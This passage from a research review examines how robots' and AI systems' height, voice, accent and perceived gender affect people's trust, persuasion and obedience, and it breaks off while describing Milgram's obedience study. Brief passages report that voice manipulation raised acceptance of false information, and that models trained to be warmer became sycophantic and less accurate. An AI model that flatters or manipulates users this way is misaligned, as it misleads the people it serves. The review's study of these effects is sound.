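In human interaction, by contrast, people generally see taller individuals as more dominant and persuasive. In *The influence of height in robot-mediated communication*, Rae, Takayama and Mutlu (2013) asked whether this carries over to telepresence robots, which are screens on wheeled stands that a remote user drives and speaks through. The robot's manufacturer usually decides how tall that user appears.

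*How Telepresence Robots Shape Communication* (Rae, 2015) gives the full results. Forty adults adjusted their chairs until their eyes were 119 cm from the floor. A robot then drove in with its operator's face about 15 cm above or below that level. The operator was always the same 20-year-old woman, who worked for the researchers from about 2,000 miles away. The experimenter introduced her as another participant and made either her or the real participant the leader of the team.

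The pair had to imagine that their bus had crashed in the desert and agree on how to rank nine objects, including a map, a mirror and some vodka, by importance for survival. Participants first made their own rankings. A computer then gave the operator a ranking that differed from the participant's by a set amount, and she argued for it from a script. The researchers measured her influence by how close the final, agreed ranking was to hers.

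When the operator was the leader, the average distance was 4.8 with the tall robot and 9.6 with the short one, so she had more influence when she appeared taller. The robot's height made no significant difference when the participant was the leader, and it had no significant overall effect on agreement. In a second task, the pair took turns proposing how to split a hypothetical $100. Height did not affect how much participants offered or whether they accepted an unfair split that gave the operator $75.

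People did behave differently in other ways. They spoke for 66% of the interaction with the short robot, compared with 59% with the tall one, and said the negotiation had done more for their self-image. Rae suggests that people may have found it jarring to have a leader who seemed so short, and resisted as a result. Adults may also have treated a child-sized robot the way they treat children.

These results are no more reliable than those for the service table. Each combination of height and role had only ten people, and the test of whether height mattered more in one role than in the other was barely significant (p = 0.049). The researchers also tested many outcomes, so some were more likely to differ by chance. The second task may have been a poor test because the pair had just spent 12 minutes cooperating.

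*Influence of Size in Augmented Reality Telepresence Avatars* (Walker, Szafir and Rae, 2019) also found that size affected influence: remote people were significantly more influential when they appeared life-size than when they appeared much smaller. Participants wore a headset that showed the remote person as a realistic figure in the room, which copied that person's movements. As in the earlier experiment, there were 40 participants, and either person could be the leader.

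People also paid less attention to the small figures, which may have been less persuasive because they were easier to ignore, rather than because of status. Walker and colleagues did not test figures larger than a person, so their results don't show that a giant avatar would be even more persuasive.

Relative height alone does not explain why these findings conflict with those from the service table. If the students in the armchairs had their eyes at about the same level as Rae's participants, a seated person in both experiments probably faced one machine above eye level and one below it. Yet the taller telepresence robot helped its operator, at least when she was leading, while the taller table did worse than the shorter one.

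### Large and small robots

The effect of size is harder to isolate in experiments that use different models of robot. *Impact of robot size and number on human-robot persuasion* (2024) compared the Nao with the larger Pepper in an experiment with 73 people and found that the Nao was more persuasive. It also found that one robot was more persuasive than a group.

Other accounts, apparently of the same project, report different results for size. In the task, described in *Effect of number of robots on perceived persuasion and competence*, participants talked to the robots and then chose between two drinks. Alam's master's thesis, *Two vs one* (2023), found that the robot's size had no effect on persuasion or compliance. *Does human gender and robot's size impact persuasiveness?* (2023) also found no direct effect and suggested that familiarity and appearance mattered instead. *Does Human Gender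 and Robots Size Impact Persuasiveness* (Alam, Lwin and colleagues, 2024) found no overall effect either, but reported that the smaller robot did better with men.

An effect that appears in only one account, or only among men, could easily be due to chance. The thesis describes eight combinations of robot size, number of robots and participant gender, so if the 73 people were spread evenly, each combination had about nine. Even a reliable difference would be hard to attribute to size. The two robots have similar human-likeness scores in the ABOT database, but the Nao walks on legs and Pepper rolls on wheels, and people may find one more appealing.

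Ratings of a wider range of machines show that people do draw conclusions from size. *Development and Testing of Psychological Conflict Resolution Strategies for Assertive Robots* (Babel, Kraus and Baumann, 2021) examined how a robot should ask people to get out of its way. In the first of two online studies, 61 people watched short videos of Pepper, the small Roomba vacuum cleaner and the CR700, an industrial cleaning machine, each driving towards the camera. After each video, they saw a sketch of the robot next to a man 1.8 m tall.

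People rated the CR700 as the most powerful of the three robots when asked about each one's strength, speed, weight and ability to harm them. They also saw it as having more authority than the other robots, and as much as a human cleaner. But they found Pepper the most uncanny, so larger robots aren't always more uncanny.

In the second study, 93 people compared Pepper and the Roomba with the TIAGo, the broad-shouldered robot that reminded some of Weerawardhana and colleagues' participants of a policeman. They rated the TIAGo the most authoritarian and the most uncanny, but no more powerful or frightening than Pepper. They rated the Roomba the least powerful.

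Whether this kind of authority makes people comply is much less clear. In the first study, participants imagined putting luggage into a train station locker while a robot needed to clean the floor where they stood. They then said whether they would move in response to various requests, from polite appeals to threats. Babel and colleagues could not produce a valid model that predicted these answers from the ratings of the robots. How much power people thought the robot had in that situation was a better predictor, at least for rude or threatening requests.

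Even that relationship depended on the setting. In the second study, the robot was trying to vacuum the participant's own kitchen just before a party, and people who thought it had more power were less willing to leave. The researchers had expected people might resent a dominant robot at home, where they tend to see it as a servant.

The Roomba's small size did make some behaviour more acceptable. At the station, people were more willing to accept the Roomba edging towards them or touching their luggage than any of the other robots or the human cleaner doing so. They accepted a threat to call security more readily from the human than from any of the robots. All of this concerns what people said they would accept after watching a video, which is a particular weakness here because a video gives little sense of standing in front of a heavy machine.

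### Status or threat

Size may convey status when a person is speaking through the machine and threat when the machine seems to be acting alone, which would reconcile these findings. Faber and colleagues similarly argue that people comply with other people because of their power, but may comply with a robotic object for a simpler reason, such as finding it cute.

Some of the evidence fits this explanation. A taller telepresence robot made its operator more persuasive only when she was the leader, perhaps because the height reinforced a status she already had. The taller service table made students more uncomfortable without making it seem more competent. Faber and colleagues also cite research in which people preferred talking to a robot below their eye level and felt safer and more comfortable with shorter robots.

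But people also attribute status to large machines that nobody appears to be operating. The CR700 drove itself, and people still rated its authority as high as a human cleaner's. In another study that Faber and colleagues cite, people judged taller humanoid robots to be more conscientious and shorter ones more neurotic. The idea that size is threatening also needs better support. Average discomfort with the tall table was below 3 on a nine-point scale, and Faber and colleagues do not report whether the students who felt most uncomfortable stopped earliest.

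Even with the service table, the students may have been doing a favour for a researcher. They knew they were in a robotics laboratory and probably assumed that a researcher wanted the questionnaire filled in.

The nature of the request could explain the difference equally well. Rae's operator was trying to win an argument, and authority helps in getting someone to give way. The table was asking for a favour, and people may be more willing to help something that seems harmless. Weerawardhana and colleagues' results fit this explanation better than the one based on a human operator. More people said they would follow the imposing TIAGo out of a burning building, but more said they would unplug a cable for the little Turtlebot, and neither robot had a visible operator. However, this explanation too was devised after the results were known, from experiments that differed in many other ways.

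Researchers could separate the two explanations by using one telepresence robot at two heights, telling half the participants that a person was controlling it and the other half that it was autonomous, and having it both argue a point and ask for a favour. None of these experiments did this, though Crowell's came closest. It used a small robot and a large one, and only some students knew about the human controller, but it measured the traits that students attributed to the robots, not what the students were willing to do for them.

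## Voice

A developer can change a machine's voice with a software update, whereas making a robot taller means rebuilding it. Voice also suits a swap test better than size or shape does, because the words can stay the same. Researchers have varied a voice's accent, pitch, speed and emotional tone, as well as how human it sounds and how well it fits the machine's body.

### Human and synthetic voices

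*Ick bin een Berlina* (Kühne, Herbold and colleagues, 2024) cites several studies in which people found human-like voices more competent, credible and trustworthy than synthetic ones, as well as evidence that synthetic speech takes more mental effort to follow. The average effect on trust is small, though, with a correlation of 0.13 in Xu and colleagues' meta-analysis.

Haresamudram and colleagues tested voice and body together by showing each of 800 online participants a three-minute video in which a travel assistant called Otto successfully planned a holiday. Otto was either a loudspeaker or a humanoid robot with lights in its eyes and mouth. Its voice was a recording of a man, the same recording distorted to sound robotic, a modern AI-generated voice, or the older text-to-speech voice built into Apple computers. The researchers left the distorted recording out of their main analysis because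 32 participants complained that it was unclear, weird or unpleasant.

Neither the body nor the voice had a significant effect on trust, whether the questions treated Otto as a person or as a tool. The voice did change how human and how likeable Otto seemed. People liked the AI-generated voice as much as the real man's, and liked the older synthetic voice less.

Voice may still affect trust despite this result. Otto made no mistakes, and the median trust rating in most groups was 6 out of 7, which left little room for a better voice to raise it. On the questions about Otto as a tool, the effect of voice was just short of significance (p = 0.051).

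### Accent

Listeners can infer a speaker's region and social class from an accent, and may have prejudices about both. People generally regard standard speech as more prestigious, but they may also prefer a machine that talks the way they do. Kühne and colleagues tested these ideas with the Berlin dialect, which is associated with the working class.

In one study, 120 German speakers watched a 31-second video of a Nao robot describing a Picasso painting. The same man had recorded the speech in standard German and in dialect, and each participant heard one version. Ratings of trust and competence did not differ significantly between the versions. Average trust was 4.72 out of 7 for standard German and 4.59 for the dialect, and competence ratings were also almost identical.

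Among those who heard the dialect, people who said they spoke it well trusted the robot more, although this explained only 7% of the variation in trust. The relationship was no longer significant (p = 0.07) once the researchers accounted for age, gender, years in Berlin and the device people used. The estimate did not shrink, so the extra variables may have just made it less precise. With only about 60 people per version, the study was too small to show whether matching a robot's dialect to the listener's helps. People who watched on a computer trusted the standard German robot more than those who used a phone or tablet, so the device may have mattered more than the accent.

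An accent may have more influence when people have something to lose. *Trust in artificial voices* (Torre, Goslin and colleagues, 2018) used a repeated investment game, similar to the trust game that Barrow and Moore used to compare robot faces. In each round, players received £8 and decided how much to invest with a computer program that spoke with either a standard southern English or a Liverpool accent. Some programs always returned more than the player invested, and others always returned less.

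When the program was generous, the 44 players invested an average of £6.34 with the standard accent and £5.30 with the Liverpool accent. When it was mean, they invested less with the standard accent (£2.14) than with the Liverpool accent (£3.06). A second experiment with 108 people and a Birmingham accent found the same pattern with smaller differences. Torre and colleagues suggest that people expected better of the program when it had the prestigious standard accent and punished it for disappointing them, which would mean that a trustworthy voice helps a machine only if the machine behaves as well as it sounds.

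### Pitch, speed and emotional tone

Pitch gives listeners an idea of a speaker's size. *The Manipulative Power of Voice Characteristics* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which speakers altered the frequency of their voices and made others overestimate their height. PsyPost's *Voice pitch influences who we trust with money* describes an experiment in which O'Connor slightly raised or lowered the pitch of 48 voices. In games where they had to trust a speaker with money, 118 students consistently preferred the higher-pitched voices. This preference is loosely consistent with the finding that students did more for a short service table than for a tall one, but the voices were human and the speakers said only "hello" or a vowel.

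There is less evidence about speed. *What Makes Synthetic Speech Sound Sarcastic?* (2026) used a current speech model to vary speed, pitch range and loudness without changing the words. An AI model that rated the recordings relied mainly on speed and gave slower speech higher scores for sarcasm, but human listeners showed a different pattern. Researchers therefore can't assume that an AI model will judge a voice the way people do.

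*If your device could smile* (2020), another study by Torre's group, used the investment game to compare a voice that sounded as if the speaker was smiling with one that did not. People trusted the smiling voice more, even as they saw more evidence that the agent was untrustworthy. This is the opposite of what happened with the prestigious accents. It is also the most worrying result because, if it holds generally, a cheerful voice could keep people relying on a system after they have good reason to stop.

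The main evidence against this is *The influence of perceived vocal traits on trusting behaviours* (Knight, Lavan and colleagues, 2021), which Torre also co-wrote. The researchers recorded one man saying short phrases such as "Hello, it's me" in a cheerful or a neutral voice. One group of listeners rated the cheerful voice clearly more trustworthy (5.3 out of 7, against 4.2). Eighty other people then played 20 rounds of the investment game with a partner who had one of these voices. On average, they invested about 7.6 out of 10 units with a generous partner and 4.2 with a mean one, and the voice made no significant difference in either case. In the first round, before players knew how the partner would behave, they invested slightly more with the cheerful voice (6.15 units, against 5.70), but the test was inconclusive.

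Knight and colleagues point out that Torre's earlier experiments used whole sentences about the game, including promises to return more money. A cheerful tone may make a promise more convincing but have no such effect on a greeting. Ratings of trustworthiness again poorly predicted what people did.

Zhang and colleagues found much larger effects. They tested a synthetic female Mandarin voice on 36 people, using an authoritative, friendly, emotional, urgent or hesitant manner. In a shopping task, the authoritative voice raised selection of the targeted option from 2.9% to 61.7%. When people asked factual questions, it raised their acceptance of false information from 22.7% to 77.3%. Participants often did not notice the manipulation, although an exaggeratedly urgent voice could make them resist.

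Effects this large from so few people need to be replicated. They may also depend on the task. Players in Knight and colleagues' game heard the same tone in every round, whereas a voice that presents several options can sound more confident about one than the others.

### When the voice does not fit the body

A human voice might lower trust in a mechanical-looking robot because it raises expectations that the machine can't meet, or because the combination is eerie. Torre and colleagues' third experiment, in which 120 people played the investment game with a Nao robot, offers some support for this. The robot had either a woman's natural voice or the same voice flattened and filtered to sound robotic. When the robot was generous, people invested slightly more if it sounded robotic, though the difference was not quite significant (p = 0.07). When it was mean, they invested more in the later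 rounds if it sounded human.

If the researchers' explanation for the accents also applies here, the robotic voice must have made the better first impression, as the mismatch idea predicts. But the experiment used only one body, so people may have preferred the robotic voice for some other reason, and might have preferred it even from a loudspeaker.

Haresamudram and colleagues tested Otto as a loudspeaker and as a humanoid, and the effect of the voice on trust did not depend on which body Otto had. This is evidence against a general problem with mismatched voices and bodies. However, people are used to loudspeakers that sound human, so neither body may have seemed a bad match for the voice. A more obvious mismatch, such as a gentle human voice coming from an industrial machine, might still matter.

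### Speech models

In most of these experiments, the voice stayed the same throughout, but current speech models can change their tone, pace and accent mid-conversation. The original voice mode in ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, used one model to transcribe the user's speech, another to write a reply and a third to read it aloud, which made conversation slow and stilted. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) describes a model that listens and speaks at the same time, can say "mhmm" while the user is talking, and slows down on request. More than 150 million people talk to ChatGPT each week, including those who only dictate to it.

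Users choose from nine preset voices, and OpenAI has added safeguards to stop the model from imitating real people. Earlier, in May 2024, the company withdrew a voice called Sky after the actor Scarlett Johansson complained that it sounded like her. Johansson had voiced an AI in the film *Her* and had turned down a request to voice the product. OpenAI said that another actor had recorded Sky and that it had not intended an imitation. In *Dynamic Voice Clones Elicit Consumer Trust*, Schanke, Burtch and Ray used the investment game to test a system that imitates the user's own voice.

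### Is speech more persuasive than text?

Talking aloud with an AI can change people's opinions. In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) divided 616 people in the UK into four groups. Three groups talked for about ten minutes with OpenAI's GPT-4o about whether feminism had gone too far or not far enough. The fourth group only recorded their own views. Compared with the fourth group, people whose AI argued "not far enough" moved 0.96 points towards that view on an 11-point scale, and people whose AI argued "too far" moved 0.38 points the other way. People whose AI had no assigned position moved 0.37 points towards "not far enough".

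All of these conversations were spoken, so they don't show whether the same arguments would have worked as well in writing. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) found that in both text and audio, AI persuaders changed people's minds more than control conversations did. But only 24 people took part in the audio version, and they could also read a transcript.

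Users also say different things to an AI when they speak than when they type. *Voice-based debate with an AI adversary is associated with increased divergent ideation* (Jain and Wang, 2026) analysed 957 debates between students and an AI. Students who spoke were wordier and repeated themselves more than those who typed, but they explored a wider range of ideas. The students chose whether to speak or type, so the two groups may have differed from the start. If speaking caused these differences, comparing speech with text is not a strict swap test, because the content of the conversation changes along with the medium.

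OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card*, a report on the model's risks, describes a much larger study from 2024, with more than 3,800 participants. Testers of GPT-4o worried that false information might be more persuasive in an emotive voice. In the study, AI audio clips shifted political opinions 78% as much as clips of a human speaker, and AI conversations shifted them 65% as much as conversations with a person. A week later, both effects had almost disappeared.

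OpenAI rated the model's persuasion risk as low for voice and medium for text, but these ratings don't show that text was more persuasive, because the experiments differed. The text experiments compared the AI with professional writers on selected political topics, while the voice experiments compared it with human speakers and measured hypothetical party preferences. A fairer comparison would randomly assign people to speech or text and give them the same task. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) describes a 28-day trial that did this with text, a neutral voice and an expressive voice. However, the trial concerned emotional support, and the paper treats the comparison as irrelevant to its main question.

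### Emotional reliance on a voice

Developers also worry that people will become attached to a voice. In the GPT-4o report, OpenAI warned that a human-like voice could encourage anthropomorphism and misplaced trust. Some early testers spoke to the model as if they had a bond with it, for example by saying, "This is our last day together."

OpenAI now tests its models for emotional reliance by checking whether their replies break the company's rules on unhealthy emotional dependence or attachment, according to its *Addendum to the GPT-5 system card*. The *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) gives results for voice. On difficult prompts from real conversations, the main GPT-Live model scored 0.82 out of 1, compared with 0.88 for its predecessor, a difference that was not statistically significant. This was the new model's lowest score in any of the six categories. On artificial prompts, it scored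 0.91, up from 0.72. OpenAI notes that real conversations are often longer and more ambiguous, and that it chose both sets of prompts to be hard, so the scores don't measure how often the model fails in ordinary use.

These scores also describe the model's replies, not their effect on people. A reply could follow all the rules and still encourage attachment because it sounds affectionate, and the published results don't compare different tones of voice. OpenAI says it will monitor users' emotional reliance over the longer term, which could provide more direct evidence.

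### Small effects that are cheap to produce

Voice arguably deserves less attention than it gets, because its average effect on trust is small and a machine's behaviour matters far more. In Knight and colleagues' experiment, whether the partner was generous or mean explained about half the variation in how much people invested.

Voice is probably the cheapest feature to vary, and the one whose changes users are least likely to notice. People would notice if a robot grew taller or its face changed shape, but they might miss a slightly firmer tone, as many of Zhang and colleagues' participants did. A company with millions of users could also profit from an effect too small for most of these experiments to detect.

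An effect that is small on average can also be larger for particular people or in particular situations. Zhang and colleagues found that people preferred an authoritative voice for factual questions and a more emotional one for shopping. A system that chose its voice to suit each listener and request might therefore influence people more than these averages suggest. This is still conjecture, because the larger experiments gave each person the same voice throughout.

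## Perceived gender

Most synthetic voices sound either male or female, and many robots also have a name, face or body shape that suggests one or the other. A machine has no sex, so its "gender" in these experiments is what people infer from such cues. People readily infer a gender, but it is much less certain whether this affects how much they trust the machine or follow its requests.

### What researchers change

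*Robot's Gendering Trouble* (Perugia and Lisy, 2022) reviewed 35 papers in which researchers gave the same humanoid robot at least two genders. The papers had 3,902 participants in total. Voice was by far the most common gender marker, and most experiments combined it with others.

| Marker | Experiments | Example (male or female version) |
|---|---|---|
| Voice | 28 | Pitch of about 110 or 210 hertz |
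| Name | 16 | James or Mary |
| Facial features | 6 | Grey or pink lips |
| Clothing | 3 | A man's hat or pink earmuffs |
| Colour | 3 | Blue or pink body |
| Hair | 2 | Short or long |
| Body shape | 2 | Straight or narrow waist |
| Pronouns | 1 | "He" or "she" for a robot called Taylor |

Some of these markers convey more than gender. A name conveys little else, but a deep voice also suggests a large speaker, so a difference in how people respond to male and female voices could be an effect of apparent size. Pink earmuffs may look silly, and people could be responding to that rather than to gender.

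The effect of one gender marker can also depend on another. In a 2006 experiment by Powers and Kiesler, 98 people watched a robot give health advice. When the robot had a short, childlike chin, 100% said they would follow the advice if the voice was male and 91% if it was female. When it had a long, adult chin, 91% said they would follow the male voice's advice and 50% the female voice's. An experiment with only one of these faces would have found either a small effect of voice or a very large one.

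Researchers often don't know whether their gender markers worked. Thirteen of the 35 papers did not check which gender people thought the robot had. In *Operationalizing Perceptions of Agent Gender*, Seaborn, Steeds and colleagues (2026) found the same problem in 54 of the 191 papers they assessed in full. In one experiment that did check, 73% of participants took a robot with an altered female voice for a male. In another, a robot with no markers seemed more male than the one in the man's hat. Ghazali and colleagues' "male" and "female" faces differed significantly in perceived gender, but both scored towards the same end of the scale. Seaborn and colleagues also note that people may see the robot Pepper as a boy in Japan and as a woman in the West. If an experiment finds no difference and did not check perceived gender, gender may not matter, or people may not have perceived the gender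 that the researchers intended.

### Three hypotheses

The opposite-gender hypothesis is that men respond better to female machines and women to male ones. The same-gender hypothesis is that people respond better to machines of their own gender, by analogy with children who prefer to play with others of their own sex. The job-fit hypothesis is that people of either gender respond best to a machine whose gender fits the stereotype for its job, such as a male security guard or a female nurse.

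To test whether people favour their own gender or the opposite one, researchers have to report men's and women's responses separately. If men favoured the female robot as much as women favoured the male one, the two robots would have the same average and gender would seem to make no difference. Such analyses used to be rare. *Gender and Robots* (2022) cites a count in which only 21 of 190 papers from a human-robot interaction conference included even a minimal analysis by participants' sex. To test whether people prefer robots whose gender fits the job, researchers have to compare at least two jobs. With only one, a female robot nurse might do better than a male one because people prefer female robots in general.

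### Asking museum visitors for money

*Persuasive Robotics* (Siegel, Breazeal and Norton, 2009) tested the effect of a robot's gender using real money at the Museum of Science in Boston. Siegel's master's thesis of the same name (2009) describes the experiment in detail. The robot, the MDS, was about 120 cm tall and had wheels, arms and an expressive face. Visitors met it in a curtained-off space, either alone or with friends or family, and received five one-dollar bills for taking part.

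The robot explained how its sensors and software worked, then asked for a donation to the MIT Media Lab, where its developers worked, to help make access to technology more equal around the world. Visitors could put any amount of the money into a box beside them and keep the rest. A hidden operator ran the robot and counted the donation after each visitor left.

The robot's voice was the only cue to its gender. A woman recorded one version and a man the other, and the man listened to the woman's recording to match its timing. The scripts were identical apart from one phrase about the money, so the comparison came close to changing only the robot's perceived gender.

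The thesis covers 49 men and 38 women. Men gave the female robot an average of $2.78 and the male robot $1.96. Women gave the female robot $2.47 and the male robot $2.61. Neither the robot's gender nor the visitor's made a statistically significant difference to these amounts. Donations clustered around $0 and $5, which makes the averages imprecise, so Siegel also compared how many people gave anything. Men were significantly more likely to donate to the female robot than to the male one (p = 0.027), while women showed no clear preference (p = 0.61).

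In the questionnaires, visitors also tended to rate the robot of the opposite gender as more credible, trustworthy and engaging, but for trust and engagement only the men's preference was significant on its own. The experiment therefore supports the opposite-gender hypothesis for men but provides little evidence about women. Women who came alone gave more often to the male robot and those with companions gave more often to the female one, but each group had only about ten women.

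The study also used only one speaker for each gender, so visitors may have responded to something else about those two voices. The team kept the same voice for long stretches, often days, because people filling in the questionnaire could overhear the robot, so the visitors who heard each voice may have differed in other ways. Perugia and Lisy list 134 participants for the published paper, which reached the same conclusion about donations.

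They also describe two replications with other robots. In one, which had 36 participants, people donated more to a female Nao than to a male one. In the other, which had 64, the robot's gender did not affect donations.

Other experiments point towards the same-gender hypothesis. In a 2012 study, 58 people watched a video of Flobi, a robot with interchangeable hair and lips, and felt closer to it when its voice matched their own gender. Ghazali and colleagues found that a match reduced people's resistance to a pushy robot but did not increase their trust in it. Perugia and Lisy counted 16 outcomes that depended on the combination of the robot's gender and the participant's, half of which favoured a match and half a mismatch. Children more consistently preferred robots of their own gender, but the evidence for adults favours neither hypothesis.

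### Robots in stereotyped jobs

There is better evidence that people apply gender stereotypes to robots. Eyssel and Hegel (2012) showed 60 people pictures of two versions of the robot Flobi, one with short hair and less defined lips and the other with long hair and more defined lips. People attributed more agency (traits such as assertiveness) to the short-haired version and more warmth to the long-haired one. They also thought each version was better suited to tasks associated with its apparent gender. According to Perugia and Lisy, each person saw both versions, which may have encouraged them to look for a contrast. Nobody had to work with the robot or take its advice.

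Tay and colleagues (2014) tested with 164 people whether a physical robot is better received when its gender fits the stereotype for its job. The robot was called John or Joan and had a matching voice. As a healthcare worker, it did tasks such as taking people's temperature, and as a security guard, it asked for help in dealing with an intruder. People felt more positive about the female healthcare robot and the male security robot than about the robots that did not fit the stereotype, but did not trust them significantly more.

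Several experiments found no advantage, or even a disadvantage, when a robot's gender fits the stereotype of its job. In *Cobbler Stick With Your Reads* (Neuteboom and de Graaf, 2021), 89 people rated a male or female robot doing an analytical or a social task, and the robot's gender had no significant effect on trust. In a study of 150 people, the apparent gender of a Pepper robot made no difference to how competent they thought it would be in various occupations. In another study, 120 people solved tasks with a Nao robot and were keener to learn with it again if its gender did not match the stereotype of the subject. An unexpected combination of gender and subject may be more interesting, at least during a single session.

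*Trusting Robocop* (Gallimore, Lyons and colleagues, 2019) compared men and women as observers of a robot. In the study, 200 people watched a video of a security robot checking visitors' badges. A visitor who seemed confused kept approaching after a final warning, and the robot drove him off with a dazzling strobe light. The video left it unclear who was at fault. Women trusted the robot more than men did and rated it more trustworthy.

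The robot always had a male voice, so the result would fit the opposite-gender hypothesis. But without a female version, the study cannot show whether the women trusted the robot more because it seemed male or would have trusted any security robot more. It also does not test job fit.

### Whether a consistent effect survives

Across all 35 papers, Perugia and Lisy found that the robot's gender had a significant overall effect on only 22 of 132 outcomes (17%). Chance alone would produce about seven significant results if gender never mattered, so gender probably has some real effect, but not a general one. None of the 15 measures of likeability, the 10 of competence or the 8 of acceptance showed a significant overall difference. The significant results mostly concerned stereotypes, such as how warm a robot seemed or which tasks suited it.

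Those results also came mainly from studies that used pictures, which give people little else to judge by. Body shape and facial features produced effects more often than voice did. But researchers tested body shape only in pictures, so the use of pictures may explain the difference.

Perugia and Lisy counted significant results and did not calculate an average effect, so their totals leave out real differences that small experiments failed to detect. Seaborn and colleagues explain that results would be hard to combine in a proper meta-analysis because researchers define and measure gender in such different ways, when they measure it at all. For now, there is reasonable support for the claim that people stereotype robots by gender, but not for the claim that a robot of a particular gender is generally more persuasive.

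Perceived gender might still have an effect in particular settings or on particular people. Perugia and Lisy added five studies from 2021 and 2022 after their main review, and the three on customer service suggested that customers prefer female robots or robots of their own gender. But later research, described in Neuroscience News' *Robot Gender and Design Influence Customer Choices*, found that male-looking service robots were more persuasive with women who felt they had little power, while customers who felt more powerful were less influenced.

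### AI agents labelled male, female or neutral

A text label is the simplest marker of gender because it changes neither pitch nor apparent size. In *AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation*, Bazazi, Karpus and Yasseri (2025) used labels with 402 people playing the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. The pair does best if both cooperate, but each player can gain more by defecting while the other cooperates. The labels described the partner as a human or an AI bot, and as male, female, non-binary or not identifying with a gender.

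Participants also predicted what their partner would do, which helps explain their choices. Someone who defects while expecting their partner to cooperate is exploiting that partner, whereas someone who defects while expecting the partner to defect may be acting out of distrust.

People cooperated with female partners 58.6% of the time and with male partners 39.7% of the time, counting human and AI partners together. Exploitation was the reason for 48.6% of defections against female partners and 18.4% of those against male partners, or roughly 20% of all decisions with female partners and 11% with male partners. People therefore cooperated more with female partners but also exploited them more often.

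The pattern was similar for humans and AI, though exploitation was most common against female AI. People cooperated significantly less with female AI than with women, but cooperation with AI and humans did not differ significantly for the other labels. According to the abstract, people distrusted male AI more than men, but in the detailed results, distrust was the most common reason for defecting against male humans, so this finding is unclear.

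None of the three hypotheses fits these results well. The game involved no job, and participants overall favoured female partners. With human partners, women cooperated more with women and less with men than expected from the general averages, which is closer to a same-gender preference. The game is also abstract, and people who exploit a labelled bot for points may treat a talking assistant differently.

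Stereotypes may matter more when an AI has authority. *Visual Anthropomorphism Shifts Evaluations of Gendered AI Managers* (2026) cites 2025 research in which people judged female AI managers more harshly than male ones after an unfavourable outcome. This suggests gender can affect how people react to a decision even when it does not affect their trust beforehand.

People may infer a chatbot's gender from its writing. Bazazi and colleagues cite evidence that people usually think of ChatGPT as male, but can see it as female when a description emphasizes its ability to give emotional support. In *A Cracked Mirror* (2026), people chat with five AI partners for three minutes each and rate how masculine or feminine each one sounds from the text alone. If people infer gender from the wording, removing a chatbot's name and voice would not make it seem gender-neutral.

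### Do gendered designs reinforce stereotypes?

Critics of female voice assistants argue that companies that give a female voice a servile role profit from a stereotype and strengthen it. Seaborn and colleagues point to assistants that accepted verbal abuse and gave silly replies. The critics' argument holds only if people apply gender stereotypes to machines and their experience with machines then affects how they think about or treat women.

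Eyssel and Hegel's results support the first claim, as do some findings about disobedient robots. In a study of 118 people, men liked male robots that firmly refused an instruction, but not female robots that did the same. In another experiment, children found a female robot's appearance less likeable when it expressed strong anger, but not a male robot's.

The claim that gendered AI systems strengthen people's stereotypes is largely untested. Perugia and Lisy list it among the gaps in the research, and Bazazi and colleagues mention it only as a possible side effect. Evidence that people apply existing stereotypes to machines doesn't establish it. A direct test would randomly assign people an AI assistant presented as male or female and then measure how they judged or treated men and women. The test would need to run for several months because the concern is about repeated exposure.

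Perugia and Lisy nevertheless conclude that gender is more harmful than useful as a design feature, since it encourages stereotyping without making robots more likeable or acceptable. This is a reasonable argument for leaving gender out, because even an uncertain harm may outweigh a small benefit. The argument is weaker in customer service, where some studies did find a benefit. For such cases, Perugia and Lisy argue that designers need not satisfy a preference that comes from discrimination. This objection doesn't require evidence that the robot changes anyone's mind, because it concerns whether a company should profit from an existing prejudice.

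They also propose challenging stereotypes with robots, for example by giving robots unexpected roles. But this would work only if people's experience with robots carries over to their views of other people. The warning about harm rests on the same untested assumption.

### Neutral designs and user choice

People tend to assign a gender to an AI even when designers choose a voice or body that seems neither male nor female. Seaborn and colleagues cite research in which listeners did so even for voices that were hard to classify, and *Visual Anthropomorphism Shifts Evaluations of Gendered AI Managers* describes a tendency to assume that an AI is male unless something marks it as female. The perceived gender of an ambiguous design may therefore depend on each user's assumptions, and designers won't know what users perceive unless they ask.

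In Bazazi and colleagues' game, labelling a partner non-binary also did not guarantee neutral treatment. When people defected against non-binary partners, 44.8% of those decisions were exploitative, which was close to the figure for female partners and far higher than the figure for male partners.

Perugia and Lisy suggest using less human-like robots for work with strong gender stereotypes. Another option is to add features that distract from gender. Hospitality Net's *Gender Characteristics of Service Robots Can Influence Customer Decisions* describes an experiment in which 156 students saw gendered faces on a tablet attached to a serving robot. According to Neuroscience News, "cute" features such as big eyes and a round face removed the difference in persuasiveness between male and female designs. But this could replace one influence with another, because cuteness may itself influence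 people, as it may have done with the short service table.

Developers can also let users choose the gender of an AI's voice. *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents* (2026) discusses an AI agent that helped run live events and had a male voice by default. Someone involved in the project asked for a female option. The paper warns that a simple switch between voices could turn a design decision into "a referendum on gender". If users preferred one voice, the developers would not know whether the reason was its gender, its tone or the personality users associated with it.

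If each voice also had its own personality, making the female version warmer and more deferential would build the stereotype into the agent's behaviour. The paper cites evidence that training a model to be warmer can make it less accurate and more likely to tell users what they want to hear, so users who picked the female voice might get worse answers without knowing it.

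## Obedience to robots in positions of authority

In the experiments described so far, people could usually ignore the machine with few consequences, and many did not much mind the requests. Obedience is a harder test of a machine's influence because the person wants to stop or thinks the order is wrong. Most studies of obedience to robots adapt the method Stanley Milgram devised in the early 1960s to test obedience to a human experimenter.

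### Milgram's procedure

In *Behavioral Study of Obedience*, Milgram (1963) recruited 40 men aged 20 to 50 for what they thought was a study of memory at Yale University. Each man met a mild-mannered accountant posing as another volunteer. The two drew slips to decide who would be the teacher and who the learner, but both slips said "Teacher", and the accountant pretended that his said "Learner". The experimenter then strapped the accountant into a chair in the next room and attached an electrode to his wrist.

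The teacher tested the learner on pairs of words and had to give him an electric shock for each wrong answer, moving one switch higher every time. The machine had 30 switches, from 15 to 450 volts, with labels from "Slight Shock" to "Danger: Severe Shock". The shocks to the learner were fake, but each teacher felt a real one of 45 volts beforehand. At 300 volts the learner pounded on the wall, and after 315 volts he fell silent.

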